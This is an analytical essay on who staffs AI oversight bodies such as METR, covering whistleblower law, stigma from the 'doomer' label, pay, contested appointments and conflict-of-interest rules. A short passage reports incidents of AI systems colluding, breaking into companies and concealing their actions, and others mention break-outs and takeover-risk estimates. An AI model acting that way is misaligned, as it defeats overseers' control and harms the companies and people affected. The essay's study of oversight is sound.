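It is also unclear how safety staff can protect themselves. In the experiments on moral objectors, colleagues seemed to resent an objection less when raising it was part of someone's job. By his own account, Korbak was doing his job when he talked to METR, but that did not protect him. Clear written rules about what employees may tell evaluators, as requested of OpenAI in the letter, would have helped either him or the company prove their case.

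The law gives employees less protection for talking to evaluators than for talking to officials. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who says that California generally protects whistleblowers who go to the government or to someone inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. Bullock thinks the law probably should not cover private safety groups. His view is reasonable, because a company could hardly keep secrets if staff could share them with any organisation that called itself a safety group. But evaluators are currently among the few people able to understand a safety warning from staff. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over its security incidents the same week that news of the firings broke, so an employee worried about those incidents had someone safer to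 tell than METR.

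## Who takes oversight jobs and who is accepted for them

Some safety staff who leave AI companies go on to check those companies from outside. In August 2026 Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team and Josh Engels quit Google DeepMind's, and both took jobs at METR. Their moves are encouraging for those who fear that insults will leave AI without overseers, but two cases don't show whether insults kept other people from applying.

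The obstructionist label could deter applicants, lead appointers to reject candidates, or drive out people already in oversight jobs. It could also change the mix of people who remain, if those most worried about catastrophe put up with the insults and others don't.

| Possible effect of the label | What would show it | What else could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| It deters applicants | Fewer qualified people apply when they have read the criticism than when they have not | Better pay at AI companies |
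| It disqualifies candidates | Officials reject a candidate over the label and accept an equally qualified one without it | Objections to a former employer or a political party |
| It drives people out | Departures rise after attacks, and the people leaving give the attacks as a reason | Budget cuts, or a new government |
| It leaves a more uniform group | Staff become more alike in their views after attacks | Hiring through friends |

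Nobody seems to have published data on who takes AI oversight jobs, but a hypothetical example shows how the group could become more uniform. Suppose 100 people can test frontier models, and 20 of them are very worried about catastrophe. Half of those 20 would apply to work for an evaluator, as would a tenth of the other 80, making 10 worried applicants and 8 others. If a campaign against "doomers" then deters one in ten of the worried applicants and half of the others, 9 worried applicants and 4 others remain, and the worried share rises from 56 to 69 per cent. The campaigners could then cite the staff as proof that all evaluators are doomers.

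### Jobs with a bad name

Sociologists call work that other people look down on "dirty work". In 1999 Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner proposed a theory of how people in such jobs, from refuse collectors to prison guards, keep their self-respect. They argued that contempt from outside pushes workers closer together, and that the workers come to see the job as a mission, dismiss their critics as ignorant or hypocritical, and care mainly about the opinions of their supporters.

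That paper had no new data. In 2007 Ashforth, Kreiner and two colleagues followed it up by interviewing 54 managers from 18 stigmatised occupations. The managers did describe giving staff reasons to be proud of the work and surrounding them with sympathetic colleagues. But the researchers interviewed nobody from ordinary occupations for comparison, and managers there also tell their staff that the work matters.

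AI evaluators may unite against critics less than this theory predicts for most dirty work. Ashforth and Kreiner thought that prestige protects people from stigma, and evaluators have rare skills that other researchers admire. Most Americans also favor independent testing. But if evaluators did unite against critics, it would do more harm than in most jobs, because someone who treats all criticism as hostile may miss real faults in a test.

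Economists have studied whether employers with bad reputations must pay more. In the 1990s Robert Frank asked graduating students at Cornell University to imagine two jobs with the same pay and conditions, writing advertisements for either the American Cancer Society or Camel cigarettes. Eighty-eight per cent chose the charity, and on average they wanted about $24,000 a year more to switch. Half of them would have switched for $15,000 or less. The choice was hypothetical, however, so the students may have overstated how much pay they would give up.

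Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List (2019) advertised real data-entry jobs and found that describing the work as socially useful attracted 25 per cent more applicants, about as many as a 36 per cent higher wage would have. Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber (2020) found, using wage records and a laboratory experiment, that work people consider immoral pays more. In the experiment, the people who minded immoral acts least were the most likely to take such work.

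These results probably don't mean that METR must pay extra to hire people. They concern employers that applicants themselves disapprove of, and someone who believes evaluators like METR are enemies of progress is unlikely to want to work for one. People worried about AI may instead disapprove of AI developers, who would then have to pay them more.

A bad reputation can also make it harder to find another job. Jiří Novák and Pawel Bilinski (2018) found that executives at tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies earned more than comparable executives elsewhere, and argued that the extra pay made up for drawbacks such as worse job prospects. An evaluator might similarly worry that no AI company or government department would hire a former "doomer".

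For now, pay is a simpler explanation than insults for any difficulty in hiring. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. At that rate, the $10 million annual budget of the American government's testing centre would cover awards for fewer than seven people. The main federal pay scale had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute advertised research posts that year at between £65,000 and £145,000, and still built a technical staff of more than 100. So some able people will accept much less money to do this work, at least when the employer is well funded and has the government's support.

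### From the companies to METR

In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains his move without mentioning being called a doomer. He thinks competition makes every leading company spend too little on safety, and he doubts that governments will restrain AI "while the frontier is invisible to everyone outside the companies". In his view, a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants to show that independent checks are possible.

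Engels explained his decision in a social media post, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *谷歌研究员离职警告* (2026). He had enjoyed his work at DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He left because he thought the risks had become too high, and recent incidents in which AI systems colluded, broke into companies and concealed their actions added to his concern. Hindustan Times also reported his warning, which covered the next five years, in *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026). At METR he planned to study why models become misaligned and whether existing safeguards are good enough.

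Both men had left their companies by late August, before Jacob Coxon's resignation and the surge of posts against AI safety that followed, so their cases are weak evidence that controversy attracts recruits. Their statements suggest that they were motivated by the incidents themselves and by how little outsiders could see. A better test would be to compare how many applications METR received in August and October, and from whom.

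The two moves fit the worry about uniformity, even if the label didn't cause it. Benton thinks holding progress at its present pace "could be a win", and Engels wrote that we need more time. People with these opinions can still test models honestly, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report suggests. But if nearly all overseers want AI to slow down, they may share the same blind spots, which critics will find easy to point out.

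Leaving a company can also be expensive. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic, resigned two months before his first shares would have vested. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value. The sacrifice makes him more credible, but an overseer can't rely on finding many people willing to give up their shares.

AI companies also compete for worried researchers. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic benefited most when researchers left companies they considered reckless, and gave the example of Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future AI. Anthropic's reputation for caution helped it recruit him and others, but Anthropic is itself a developer. Besides a mission, it could offer them shares, which evaluators could not.

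### Twice called a doomer, twice appointed

Paul Christiano's career is the best available test of whether the label disqualifies people. In March 2024 he was about to join the US AI Safety Institute, as the government's testing centre was first called. VentureBeat reported that employees of the institute's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), were outraged because they feared his association with effective altruism could compromise the institute's objectivity. Some had supposedly threatened to resign.

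The evidence for this revolt came from two anonymous sources at an agency with more than 3,000 employees. VentureBeat also quoted Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, who called Christiano "extremely qualified" for tasks such as assessing chemical and biological risks. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported in April that Christiano had got the job. Ars Technica announced the appointment under the headline *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, which Slashdot repeated. According to Slashdot, officials defended him and the institute's other new leaders as the best in their fields.

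The same thing happened in September 2026, when Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. Axios described him by his profession in its headline, *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026), while Ammon News used the label "doomer" in *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026), a reprint from TechCrunch. The OpenAI Foundation presented his concern about catastrophe as a qualification. It praised him as "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said it wanted people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions.

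A company under scrutiny for break-outs has good reason to appoint someone known for worrying about AI risk. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years. He also asked the world to judge OpenAI by behaviour that outsiders can verify, and said his joining was not an endorsement.

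Some safety researchers feared that a seat on OpenAI's board would make one member less willing to criticise the company, but it had not silenced him by November. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports a lecture in which he said of AI companies' work on algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now."

The label did not keep Christiano out of either post, but his new post limited what he could do in the old one. He remained a senior technical adviser at the government's testing centre. According to the OpenAI Foundation's notice, he will take no part there in anything related to OpenAI or in any evaluation of a model. This is a sensible precaution, but a centre short of experts can no longer have one of the most experienced work on its tests.

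His appointment also affected his wife's reputation, since critics used their marriage to question METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The problem will recur whenever METR assesses OpenAI, because critics can question the result unless she stays off the project. Many people in the field know one another, so one person's move into oversight can make another person harder to accept in an oversight role.

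### A director gone within days

Officials did reject someone in April 2026, apparently for a different reason. The Commerce Department had picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to direct the testing centre. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reports that he had to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives a milder account, in which the department chose someone else while Burns was still completing the paperwork and thanked him for his willingness to serve.

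Effective altruism and Burns's opinions about risk are not the reason in either account. If the Post is right, the problem was that he had worked at Anthropic. Officials may have had a legitimate concern about a conflict of interest, since the centre tests Anthropic's models, but then they should also have objected to his time at OpenAI. Political dislike of Anthropic seems at least as likely an explanation.

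A similar objection appeared the same month in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). It describes how Jason Matheny, a technology adviser to President Biden, used a little-known law to hire staff. He and his hires had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, which some critics called a conflict of interest. The critics were concerned about whom the officials might favour, and the same concern would have applied if the officials had all been optimistic about AI.

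Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had no ties to AI companies, but his appointment didn't give the centre stable leadership. He had held senior posts in government science and then at MITRE, a technical research nonprofit. According to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026), he resigned in July after about three months, and the director of NIST took over as acting head. ABC News reported that the centre still had no permanent head in November.

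The institute's staff could easily have left for other reasons. Fortune (2025) covered planned layoffs there in February 2025, when most of the staff were still on probation and so easy to dismiss. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials out of the centre, and an official blamed coordination problems. Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis (2021) studied the careers of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 and found that senior career staff left more often after presidential elections, especially from agencies whose views differed from the new president's. An AI safety institute set up under Biden would have been at risk of such departures even if nobody had used the word "doomer".

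Two contested appointments suggest that a link to a particular company can be a bigger obstacle to getting an oversight job than a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe. But two cases are too few to establish much, and different administrations made the appointments.

### Everybody has worked for somebody

Anyone judging a frontier model needs to know how developers train it, how it might cheat on a test and what a safeguard can miss. People learn most of this by working for developers, because developers have the strongest models. Those who learn it elsewhere have often received money from charities that fund AI safety. Ruling out everyone who has worked for a developer or taken such money therefore excludes most of the people who can do the job.

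Bak-Coleman cites Page Hedley, who runs an evaluator called Guidelight. Hedley had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, held a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. A recruiter would consider this excellent preparation, but Bak-Coleman sees a revolving door and asks how we would feel if people with similar ties to Shell or BP inspected oil companies.

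His comparison is fair on trust, but oil inspectors can learn their trade in universities, government agencies and hundreds of companies, and the AI field has had little time to develop such alternatives. Either objection to a candidate may be reasonable alone. Together, the capture charge rules out former company staff and the obstructionist label rules out people from safety charities, which leaves mostly people who have never examined a frontier model from the inside.

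Some of the alternatives have ties as well. Curi reports that a former adviser to Trump suggested John Carmack, a celebrated games programmer, but Carmack founded an AI company in 2022. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies review one another's models. These companies have the expertise, but each would gain from finding fault with a rival and would have to show its secrets to competitors. The contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Axios that many existing evaluations omit things like how often a model creates security flaws in software. People from outside the safety movement may therefore notice gaps that its members have missed.

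### What better hiring would cost

Waiting periods are the most direct answer to the revolving door between evaluators and AI developers. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia found in 2016 that credit-rating analysts who later joined a company they rated had given it inflated ratings before the move. An evaluator hoping for a job at Anthropic faces a similar temptation, and AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, covers only people who already work at a developer. A rule that nobody may join a company within a year of assessing it would reduce the temptation. It would also deter people who want to be free to take a job at a developer, unless the evaluation organization paid them during the wait.

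A waiting period before starting work has a different drawback, because knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly. If METR had made Benton wait a year before doing any work, much of what he knew would have been out of date. It could instead keep him off assessments of Anthropic for that year and have him work on OpenAI or Google. American ethics rules normally treat federal officials this way, keeping them out of matters that involve a former employer for a year. The same rule might have dealt with Burns's past without removing him, though a director who can't discuss one of the leading developers would have to delegate a good deal. METR's policy is more flexible. Under it, METR considers whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict would trust the assessment materially less. METR can therefore weigh each case, but it is judging its own conflicts.

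If the government paid evaluators, they would no longer depend on donors. Fifty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year, which is two and a half times the American centre's present budget but small by the standards of national security. Each salary would still be only a third of OpenAI's average stock award, and paying civil servants more than cabinet members is politically awkward. Public employees also depend on politicians, as Burns discovered. Guaranteeing several years of funding and protecting staff from dismissal over their findings would give evaluators more independence than a high salary alone.

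Hiring auditors and security specialists could enlarge the pool of people for oversight jobs. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has done this at its new Frontier Security Institute, whose senior staff include a former commander of a US Navy destroyer, a former acting secretary of commerce and a former RAND researcher. Such people are hard to portray as enemies of national strength. However, CAIS's new president came from Elon Musk's company xAI, so its expertise in frontier AI still comes partly from inside the industry. Auditors and security specialists also need time to learn how models behave, and their firms may want other business from the developer, as with Accenture and Anthropic. In a mixed team, an auditor could control the evidence and the wording of the report while a former company researcher interprets the model's behaviour.

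Recruiters may also attract different people by changing the advertisement. Elizabeth Linos (2018) worked with the police in Chattanooga, Tennessee, another employer with a disputed reputation, and sent residents postcards with randomly chosen messages. People who received a message about the challenge of the job or a long-term career were about three times as likely to apply as those who received the standard one. A message about public service made no difference. Police work is very different from AI evaluation, but an evaluator that advertises only a mission to save humanity may be missing good testers who would come for the technical puzzle. Trying a different advertisement would cost almost nothing.

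Rotation limits how close evaluators grow to the people they check. The lead partner on an American public company's audit must leave that role after five years, and a nuclear resident inspector can stay at one site for at most seven. For AI, those periods seem too long, since embedded evaluators and company researchers may be friends before the work begins. But if it takes three months to learn a developer's systems, evaluators who moved every year would spend a quarter of their time learning, compared with a twelfth if they moved every three years. Rotation also needs spare people, and METR has few. Until the field grows, moving one or two members of a team at a time would preserve some of the knowledge, but also some of the friendships.
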